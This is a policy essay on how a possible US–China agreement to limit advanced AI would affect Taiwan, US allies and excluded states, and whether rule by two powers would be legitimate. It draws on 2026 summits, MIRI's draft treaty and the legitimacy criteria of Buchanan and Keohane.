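Taiwanese companies make more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Nvidia's newest AI computing platform uses 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and OpenAI chose TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, to make its first chip. West Germany had far less influence when the superpowers drafted a nuclear treaty without it in the 1960s, because neither needed German factories to build its weapons.

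Any serious limit on compute would therefore affect Taiwan directly. TSMC would lose sales if the two powers capped the number of new AI chips. Inspectors would also want to count chips as they left its factories, as MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both require. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without formally joining, but this does not settle who would inspect the factories. Taiwan would probably not admit Chinese officials, and Beijing might refuse any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate government.

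Washington could also offer Beijing concessions on Taiwan in exchange for a limit on advanced AI. It could let TSMC make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, which might benefit Taiwan's economy. But selling Taiwan fewer weapons or declaring opposition to Taiwanese independence would weaken Taiwan's security or its international position without giving it anything in return.

### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

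Many Taiwanese hope their chip industry protects them, an idea known as the "silicon shield". On this view, China will not attack because it would lose chips it needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs those chips too.

The Chinese half of the argument is weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before advanced AI existed. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. If China stops relying on Taiwan's factories, a war that destroyed them would set back American AI much more than Chinese AI. Sanctions and the war itself would still be dangers for China, but they do not depend on chips.

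The American half of the argument, that the United States has its own reasons to protect Taiwan, is stronger, at least for now. Taiwan's government makes this argument openly. A senior Taiwanese diplomat says in AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that arming the island serves American interests partly because Taiwan supplies the world with semiconductors. An American analyst quoted in Taipei Times' *US recognizes Taiwan's value* (2026) says that Washington would not give up Taiwan for soybeans and Boeing jets.

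But Trump wants to end American dependence on Taiwan's chips. He told Fox News in May that he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to America. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona, and Taiwan has pledged to invest $250 billion in American chipmaking, including TSMC's share. Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that chipmaking can move fast enough to matter in the AI race, because of shortages of labour and water. Taiwan is therefore probably safer from being traded away by the United States now than it will be in ten years.

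A joint limit on AI could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" sooner, because the United States would need fewer new chips. But the limit could strengthen the shield if both countries relied on Taiwan's chip factories to show that neither was cheating.

### What happened at the three summits

Xi warned Trump in Beijing in May that the two countries could come into conflict if Washington mishandled Taiwan. Trump did not change the official American wording on the island. But when Fox News asked whether he would approve a $14 billion arms package for it, he said, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China." He also called the package "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return, though Fortune notes that he had been pushing China to buy American goods and put pressure on Iran.

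Taiwan's presidential office replied that American policy had not changed and that the law requires the arms sales. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thought Trump's remarks reflected one of Taiwan's nightmares, that it would be bargained over without having a say.

Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026) reported that in June Trump was still "looking at" the arms sale to Taiwan and was willing to talk to its president, Lai Ching-te. In August the Republican congressman Michael McCaul predicted that Trump would soon submit the package to Congress and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). Trump was still holding the package in November.

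At the Washington summit in September, Xi asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. Trump said afterwards that they had not talked about Taiwan much. The White House list of results did not mention the island, but it did refer to the United States and China as allies in the Second World War. This upset Taipei, as Chew (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, because the wartime ally was the Republic of China, whose government fled to Taiwan in 1949. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister accused Beijing of trying to claim the Republic of China's role in the war.

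Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in the relationship. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Earlier administrations used the same wording, so Xi had still not got the United States to say it "opposes" independence. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group nonetheless told Reuters that the American stance on Taiwan was among China's gains from the summits, in a report republished by AsiaOne.

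Other American support has continued. Taiwan's defence minister said in late September that he had received no notice of changes to arms sales, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). An $11 billion package from December 2025 is going ahead. Taiwan received its first five F-16V fighters, of 66 on order, in October and November. Some delays have little to do with China. American factories cannot make enough missiles, and US forces are using the same types in the war with Iran. These shortages do not explain the delay to the $14 billion package, which is waiting for Trump's decision.

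The uncertainty has apparently not changed Taiwanese opinion much. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) cites polls from the past five years in which about half the public expected the United States to send troops if China invaded and about half did not.

### Tokyo and Seoul

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and China has harshly criticised her government ever since. *Takaichi scrambles to reach Trump before he sees Xi* (Sasmita, 2026) describes her efforts to meet Trump in New York before his September summit with Xi. Trump phoned her after the summit, and she called his account of the talks fairly detailed. Ríos (2026), in *Japón ante el nuevo entendimiento entre Trump y Xi*, thinks the call itself was revealing, because Tokyo needed to hear from Trump what had happened.

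Japan Today's *Japan worries U.S., China, Russia could cozy up at 3-way summit* (2026) reports that some in Japan feared the November meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin would be a new Yalta. West German critics had made the same comparison when they opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Takaichi spoke to Trump the day before the summit, and he phoned her for 20 minutes afterwards. She was treated much better than Sato was in 1971, but being briefed on what the leaders discussed does not give an ally the right to object to it.

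South Korea's reaction is harder to judge. Before Xi's September visit, its foreign minister joined US and Japanese counterparts in supporting peace in the Taiwan Strait, according to Prokerala's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). For several years, polls have found that roughly seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. This support suggests some doubt about American protection, but it also reflects fear of North Korea and predates this year's summits. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, so a limit on compute would affect them almost as directly as it would affect TSMC.

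### Has anyone linked AI to Taiwan?

Trump has said that he linked arms for Taiwan to China's conduct, but there is no comparable evidence that he has linked them to AI. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, noted that neither government's published results from the September summit mentioned Taiwan. Those results did include the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

The closest thing to a link between Taiwan and the AI talks is Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, described in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). In that account, Xi suggested cooperation on AI and other subjects, and warned that differences over Taiwan could undermine the relationship. A dispute over Taiwan could therefore end the AI talks, along with much else, but the account does not show that Xi offered to limit Chinese AI in exchange for a concession on Taiwan.

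Everything beyond that is speculation, but it is reasonable to think that the risk to Taiwan grows with how much the AI deal requires of China. China gives up almost nothing by answering an emergency line, so it cannot expect much in return. It would give up far more by capping its models or restricting open-weight releases, and it could then ask for much more.

Taiwan could also lose without an explicit trade. Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University in Taiwan expected in September that both powers would set the issue of Taiwan aside for a while to avoid spoiling two more summits planned for that year. Ma thought arms sales would resume eventually. But a permanent AI dialogue would bring further summits, and each would give Washington another reason to postpone a sale.

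### What allies would gain

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be among the first to suffer in a war between the United States and China. China sends ships and aircraft towards Taiwan almost every day, and a faulty AI warning system or an unexplained cyberattack could turn an incident there into a battle. A US-China channel for AI incidents could therefore protect US allies more than it protects Americans.

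Wang (2026), in *On Taiwan, the Trump-Xi summit offered more than optics*, argues that the Beijing summit laid the groundwork for more predictable relations, including across the Taiwan Strait. In Snyder's terms, calmer relations reduce the risk of entrapment. They increase the fear of abandonment only if the allies suspect that their interests are being sacrificed to achieve them, and the stalled arms package gives Taiwan reason to suspect this.

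### What a credible assurance would have to say

The United States could give its allies a written assurance before negotiating limits on AI. The 1982 text is a useful model, but it would need several changes.

| Subject | The 1982 assurances and cables | What an AI assurance would need |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sales | The United States had not agreed to end them or to consult Beijing | It will not delay or reduce them in return for any promise about AI |
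| Taiwan's status | It had not agreed to take a position on sovereignty | No AI agreement will change American wording on independence |
| Chips | Nothing | Taiwan must consent to any limit on its factories and to the choice of inspectors |
| Consultation | Taiwan received the main terms five weeks before the communiqué | Taiwan, Japan and South Korea see a draft early enough to object |
| Chinese pressure | A more hostile policy would invalidate the understanding | A blockade or attack ends any concessions on chips |
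| Enforcement | None | Congress reviews any pause in arms sales |

The promises would have to cover the future, since the main flaw in the 1982 text is that it is written in the past tense. They would also have to be public from the start. The United States could issue them alone, as it did in 1982, because China would almost certainly refuse to sign a document that mentioned arms for Taiwan. Beijing might still leave the AI talks in protest, which would suggest it had hoped for concessions on Taiwan.

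This promise would also have drawbacks for the United States, because the president could no longer use the arms package as a bargaining chip and a more confident Taiwanese government might take more risks with Beijing.

Words alone would not persuade Taipei, however. Since 2017 Congress has passed 11 laws that mention the Six Assurances, yet Trump still said that the arms package depended on China. Reagan's message was easier to believe because it came with aircraft. Trump could do the equivalent now by deciding on the $14 billion package before any negotiation on AI limits begins.

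Congress could also make the promise harder to break. The Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, a pending bill, would have Congress review any presidential move to pause arms sales to Taiwan, negotiate with Beijing about them, or change the American position on sovereignty. The bill does not cover chips or AI. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and they could add chips and AI.

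## How would other excluded states respond?

Most other states would probably accept a US–China deal that limited only American and Chinese AI. Many would resist one that restricted their own chips and models, and a few could seriously weaken it. Because the two powers have not yet agreed on any limits, the best evidence is how other governments behaved in 2026, when Washington cut off access to American models and Beijing offered them Chinese ones.

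### Six possible responses

| Response | What it takes | How far it could defeat a two-power regime |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Customs checks, and inspectors if the country has large data centres | Not at all, unless it enforces the rules carelessly |
| Bargain for a seat or for benefits | Something the two need, such as chipmaking machines, a large market or a UN veto | It would change the rules more than break them |
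| Hedge between the two | Diplomats, and two suppliers that compete for partners | A little while they compete, hardly at all once they apply the same rule |
| Build its own capability | Hundreds of billions of dollars, electricity and imported chips | Seriously, but only after years and only if the chips keep coming |
| Host what the two forbid | A data centre, chips and a tolerance for sanctions | Badly if the limits are low, much less if they are high |
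| Support a rival forum | Money, diplomats and willing members | Indirectly, by helping governments to refuse together |

Bargaining works best for countries that supply something the regime needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the American AI industry depends on machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and advises them not to use these supplies as a threat. But a regime that tracked every chip from the factory would need their cooperation, and they could ask for a vote in return.

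Kazakhstan, for example, hedged in 2026 by joining both China's new AI organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. It can hedge because the two powers are competing for partners. If they agreed to withhold the same chips and models, Kazakhstan would have nobody else to turn to, so hedging would fail against the kind of regime that third states have most reason to fear.

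Building an independent capability costs far more. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort by Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, even if it concentrated on industrial uses. Five American companies are likely to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. The effort would also depend on chips that Washington controls. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

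A freeze on American and Chinese models would make it easier for other states to catch up. MIRI expects the two powers' lead to last a couple of years. To keep it longer, they would have to deny chips to other states as well as restrain themselves.

### Open models and rented computers

A government can get a dangerous model without training it, by downloading an open-weight one such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training produces), according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). At four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Together, those chips cost well under $1 million in 2025, so almost any government could run the model whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed.

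Customers can train models on rented chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100, reaching the upper training limit in MIRI's draft treaty would cost about $560,000. The host country would need a data centre and would have to be willing not to ask what its customers were doing. Some other treaty proposals set the limit a thousand times higher. A training run of that size would cost about $560 million and be much harder for the host to hide.

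The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips could be a model for closing this gap, but a joint regime would have to check customers from every country, not only China. The two powers could also threaten to stop chip deliveries to a host country. That would probably deter Malaysia, which has a growing data-centre industry to protect, more than a government already under heavy sanctions.

### Europe after the June cut-off

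In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met days later in Évian, France. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, because Europe needed such tools to defend its energy, water and health networks. The leaders compromised on a "trusted partners" formula, under which selected countries and companies could use the most powerful models on terms acceptable to the United States. This would leave some allies with better access than others.

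Macron was asking for a benefit, not a vote on the rules. At the summit, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Neither Macron's request nor Canada's support suggests that US allies would reject unequal rules outright. But Europeans could still download Chinese models at the time, and a joint regime might remove that alternative.

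By September, European leaders were asking for restraint as well as access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe could benefit from frontier AI without developing it, and she endorsed the campaign to "pace the frontier" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also includes a plan to work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

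On 21 September von der Leyen and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also suggests an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. The signatories wanted to do all this without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The United States and China were not among the signatories, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether such rules can work without the two countries.

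Trump and Xi met three days later and agreed on their own incident line. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero complained that Europe was now part of the "N-2", meaning everyone except the two powers. She worried that the two would manage incidents between themselves while the EU regulated products it does not make, though she did not object to the incident line itself.

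The EU can impose some duties on AI companies without being party to a US-China agreement. Its AI Act already provides for model evaluation and incident reports, and companies must follow it to sell in Europe. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies also pledged in a Paris declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). If the companies keep that promise, other countries could hear of an accident without waiting for Washington or Beijing. But European law cannot make a company offer a model that its own government has told it to withhold.

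### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the September appeal. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead offered the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's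 expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it, as do India and Russia. If the two powers began exchanging testing methods, the compact could extend the practice to other countries. The compact does not yet define how capable a model must be before the rules apply, or the consequences for countries that ignore them.

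American support is also doubtful. The G20's innovation ministers agreed on a statement about emerging technologies on 2 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The statement dealt with subjects such as workforce skills, intellectual property and investment, and favoured policies that promote innovation. Washington may find it much harder to accept independent checks on American companies.

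### India and Russia

India does not appear to have taken a public position on the US–China AI dialogue, and it was not an original signatory of the September appeal. It has kept up relations with both sides. It took part in the G7's discussions as a partner country, and on 12 and 13 September it hosted the annual summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. Xi attended the summit on his first trip to India in seven years, less than two weeks before he went to Washington (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*).

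India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best guide to how it might react. A regime that let China help decide what Indian companies may train would revive India's old grievance about China's higher status under the treaty. But India depends on imported AI chips, so it could not respond to exclusion as it did in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device. It would probably bargain first, mainly by offering access to its large market and its engineers.

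Russia has less advanced AI to lose, and it could obstruct a deal in more ways. It could veto UN sanctions against a country that broke the deal's rules. Its nuclear weapons would also make the military strikes in MIRI's draft far too dangerous to use against a Russian data centre. Western sanctions already restrict Russia's chip supply, so most additional pressure would have to come from China.

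Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi for more than an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that they discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, but there is no sign that they discussed AI. Russia has a place in nuclear talks because of its arsenal. If limits on AI affected its armed forces, it would probably demand a place in talks on AI too.

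### Developing countries at the United Nations

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Capacity-building means help with the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

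The ranking suggests that many governments would judge a US–China deal mainly by what it did for their access to AI. At a Geneva side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands complained of a practical problem: AI companies were arriving, but local people lacked the training to work for them. Speakers wanted the region to have a collective voice, according to a G20 Interfaith Forum summary (2026).

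The UN dialogue cannot block a two-power deal. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that the UN's new mechanisms do not aim to enforce a universal approach. Tanner and colleagues add that the dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The United States also opposes giving the UN much authority over AI. When the UN launched the dialogue in 2025, the United States was the only country to push back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, while China sided with developing countries that wanted every country included. In September 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But governments increasingly want to be heard on AI. According to the Center on International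 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote open-source cooperation, narrow the digital divide and make AI safe and available worldwide. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited every country to join a month earlier, as the G7 discussed trusted partners, but the United States has not joined.

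The organisation is compatible with China's official rejection of two-power rule. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. The organisation also gives smaller members a seat, which they lack in the US–China talks. But China's doctrine against sharing world leadership with Washington has not stopped Beijing from founding and hosting the organisation and supplying the technology that makes it attractive.

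Zweifel-Keegan points out that countries adopting open Chinese models also come to rely on Chinese standards. China cannot afford enough computing power to serve the world from its own data centres, and open models shift that cost to the countries that use them.

Some bargains with the United States would now be awkward for China. Agreeing to restrict powerful open models, for example, would take away much of what it had promised the organisation's other members. China could also use the organisation to bring those members into a deal it had already made, much as the Soviet Union pressed its clients to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has announced no such plan.

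For now, the United States and China are competing for AI partners. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both countries' efforts. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. In it, the department tells countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send the letter.

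To enforce a joint regime on AI, the United States and China would each have to discipline their own partners, as Coe and Vaynman argue the superpowers did over nuclear weapons. But each is now attracting partners by offering what the other withholds.

### Would third states welcome a deal or resist it?

Excluded states have good reasons to welcome limits on American and Chinese AI. They can suffer from accidents with models they do not control, as Australia did when an OpenAI model entered a government health site. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain these risks (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Limits that applied only to the two powers would do little harm to most other countries and would give those with AI industries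 time to catch up.

The case is weaker when the limits apply to third states too. A country that stayed outside the rules would still benefit if everyone else's restraint prevented a disaster, and it could keep using the technology others had given up. Even a government that takes the danger seriously could therefore prefer to let others accept the limits. A ban on new free Chinese models would immediately hurt a poor country that relies on them, while the benefit would be uncertain.

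Excluded states seem less likely to resist purely on principle, because governments often accept unequal arrangements when they get something in return. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example. Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation have attracted dozens of members between them, although each has one dominant sponsor. India could still resist on principle, and any reluctant government could cite principle as a respectable reason to delay.

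The United States and China could improve their chances of winning support from excluded states by letting those states check whether a deal was making them safer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that states should have evaluation and verification systems for judging frontier AI. A smaller step would be to warn every country affected by an accident. Either step would give excluded states some benefit, but not enough to make up for losing access to chips and models.

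## Would rule by two powers be legitimate?

An institution is legitimate if it has a right to use its power. Other countries might follow American and Chinese rules on AI because they need chips or fear punishment. Their obedience would show that the United States and China have power over them, but not that this power is legitimate. Each of the two can limit its own AI companies without special authority. Their claim to govern other countries' AI would be weak under the existing plans, though a grave enough danger and a better design could strengthen it.

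### What gives an institution the right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish between an institution that has the right to rule and one that people merely believe has it. If an institution has the right, people have a reason to respect its rules even when they disagree with a particular one. A government that thought a legitimate council had set the limit on AI training too low should therefore argue for a higher limit instead of ignoring the existing one.

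Legitimacy can be judged by procedure, especially consent, or by results. Buchanan and Keohane use both because they find every simple test of consent inadequate. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so their consent cannot give an institution the right to rule, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may have no real choice, since staying out of a body such as the World Trade Organization is very costly. An equal vote for everyone on earth is impossible for now, because no worldwide political community or electoral system exists.

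Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose several criteria. MIRI's draft treaty, the most detailed plan for two-power rule, does poorly on most of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect rights continue to agree | Countries may refuse to join, but they then lose access to AI chips, and the two powers can amend the treaty without the other members |
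| Minimal morality | The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights | Depends mainly on how members use force and monitor researchers |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better | Strong if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, much weaker if not |
| Integrity | The institution follows its own rules and pursues its stated goals | Unknown until it operates |
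| Openness to criticism | Outsiders get the information they need to judge the institution and press for changes | The technical body gives everything to Washington and Beijing, and its director decides what others see |

Buchanan and Keohane say that the more of their criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but that it can be legitimate without meeting all of them or being fully just. They would also tolerate a serious fault if there were no acceptable alternative and the institution were able and willing to correct it.

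But these criteria were written for bodies that mostly do not use force. MIRI's draft would let a member bomb another country's data centre, so it should have to meet a stricter standard than the World Trade Organization does.

### How international law has treated great powers

*Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) describes how international law, which treats all sovereign states as equals, has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. Simpson calls the result "legalised hegemony". As he restates the definition in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, an elite of states treat one another roughly as equals, and smaller states recognise the elite's superior status "as a political fact". The elite gains constitutional privileges and duties.

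The United Nations Charter is a modern precedent for giving a few countries special powers. It declares all members equal but gives five of them permanent Security Council seats and a veto. Fifty countries negotiated and signed it at San Francisco in 1945, including many smaller ones that disliked the veto.

Smaller states do not always accept arrangements that favor the great powers. At the Hague conference of 1907, the leading powers wanted their own judges to sit permanently on a proposed world court, with judges from other countries taking turns. Brazil led the opposition, and the conference failed to agree on how to choose the judges. A council of only the United States and China would be more exclusive than that plan.

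The draft treaty's rules on force would go further still. They would allow force against countries that have attacked nobody but may be building superintelligence, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. This would write into a treaty a version of the broadest doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, which most states do not accept. Simpson suggests that one could see that doctrine as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony.

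Simpson's history shows that privileged powers can be lawful. But a country may sign an unequal treaty only because refusing would be worse, so Buchanan and Keohane's objection to consent still applies.

### Most of humanity would have no voice

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Only Americans, about 4% of humanity, can vote either government out of office. Everyone else would live under decisions by leaders they could not remove, including decisions about which AI models their hospitals and companies could use.

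The best defense of joint rule is that most people have no voice in frontier AI now. American and Chinese companies can release a dangerous model without asking anyone in Nigeria or Brazil. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting without restraint. A deal that limited American and Chinese models could therefore protect people in other countries even if they had no part in writing it.

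This reply does not justify excluding other countries from decisions about their own AI. Wider negotiations are also possible. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that universal membership of the UN's main bodies does not appear to limit states' participation in AI governance. In 2021, for example, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics despite strong opposition from Russia, Iran and others during the negotiations. But the recommendation is not binding and the United States was only an observer, so its adoption is weak evidence that so many governments could agree on enforceable limits.

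Countries can also have a say in decisions without having a veto. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution trying to stop an unjust war does not become illegitimate because the democracy waging the war objects. Similarly, a country secretly building a dangerous AI system should not be able to block an inspection, but countries that have done nothing wrong should still have a say in the rules for inspections.

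### The two would judge their own case

American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, and their governments have allowed them to. Under the draft treaty, the same governments would decide whether anyone had broken the rules. They would also be the only members required to fund the regular budget.

Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards, information and the ability to punish failure to meet them. They add that it matters who holds an institution to account. The World Bank has traditionally been very accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that it considers the people its rules affect. The draft's technical body would have the same problem, since the Council could recall its director and either power could veto its decisions.

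Supporters of joint rule reply that the United States and China would watch each other more closely than any neutral court could. Each would run its own checks and have a strong interest in exposing the other's secret projects. Supporters also argue that no outside judge could force either country to obey.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a good safeguard against one cheating the other, but a poor one when both want the same thing, such as an exemption for their armed forces or a rule that keeps an Indian company from catching up. An independent panel could hear other countries' complaints in such cases without having to settle disputes between the two powers. Giving outsiders a deciding vote in those disputes would be much harder, and the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that either power would accept it.

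### Both governments would gain tools of control

A two-power regime would recognise China's government, which its citizens cannot vote out, as a guardian of world safety. It would also give both governments new ways to monitor their own people. MIRI's draft allows officials to check the employment of people who used to do restricted research and to place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations.

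Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A wider monitoring system could cover the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. If governments also monitored employees of the major chip companies, the number would reach about a million.

Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent for restricting research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect a much larger field than nuclear research.

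Plan A would publish research, but its main weakness on legitimacy is that it would open most AI use to government monitoring. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has elaborate penalties for leaving the deal but no comparable way to enforce its privacy promises. The two governments could quietly break those promises while continuing to monitor AI use.

Defenders of joint governance reply that a race would be worse for freedom. A government racing to build superintelligence has reason to work quickly and in secret, without asking the public. Whoever controlled the winning system could also use its power at home. The argument is serious if superintelligence is close and controllable. But it does not justify reading people's conversations with AI models when counting chips and checking cables would provide enough evidence.

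The Chinese government can already monitor its researchers without a treaty, so the new powers would probably change more in the United States. American courts and journalists could resist abuses, but a government could use the treaty's secrecy rules to hide those abuses from them.

### A temporary privilege can become permanent

The countries that disliked the Security Council veto in 1945 got a chance to revisit it. The Charter required the General Assembly to consider holding a review conference after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at an appropriate time, but it never has. The Council gained four seats in 1965, none of them with a veto. Amending the Charter requires the approval of all five permanent members, so each can block any attempt to remove its veto.

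This makes failure hard to correct. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the UN Security Council is less legitimate if its procedures prevent it from stopping large-scale human rights violations, which is now one of its stated goals. They later wrote *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, about the Council's legitimacy in decisions about military force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar warning. Article VI commits members to negotiate on disarmament and on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", but it sets no deadline or penalty. In 1995 countries without nuclear weapons could have pushed for a fixed-term extension, which would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers, but they agreed to make the treaty permanent. The world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as in the mid-1980s, so the promise was not entirely empty, but all five recognised nuclear powers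 still have nuclear weapons.

The Security Council veto was permanent from the start, and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set no deadline for eliminating nuclear arsenals, so neither privilege had a fixed end date. These examples show that powerful states rarely give up an advantage because of a vague promise or a review they can block. MIRI's draft repeats both mistakes, since it has no end date and its Council controls all amendments.

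Experts also see some risk of entrenchment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of respondents said a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. But 53% expected a conflict between the United States and China to do so, so avoiding a treaty would not necessarily spread AI more widely.

The best reply to this objection is that the danger might outlast any date the negotiators chose. Ending limits on superintelligence after ten years would be foolish if nobody yet knew how to build it safely. But the treaty could keep its safety rules indefinitely and still end the two powers' privileges by having the exclusive Council expire after five years.

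A related question is who should decide when to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits include a consensus on safety methods but not public approval.

### The case for letting the two act first

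The strongest defence of a two-power regime is urgency. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI could outperform people at every task. If they were right, waiting until all 193 UN members agreed could do far more harm than starting with an unfair council.

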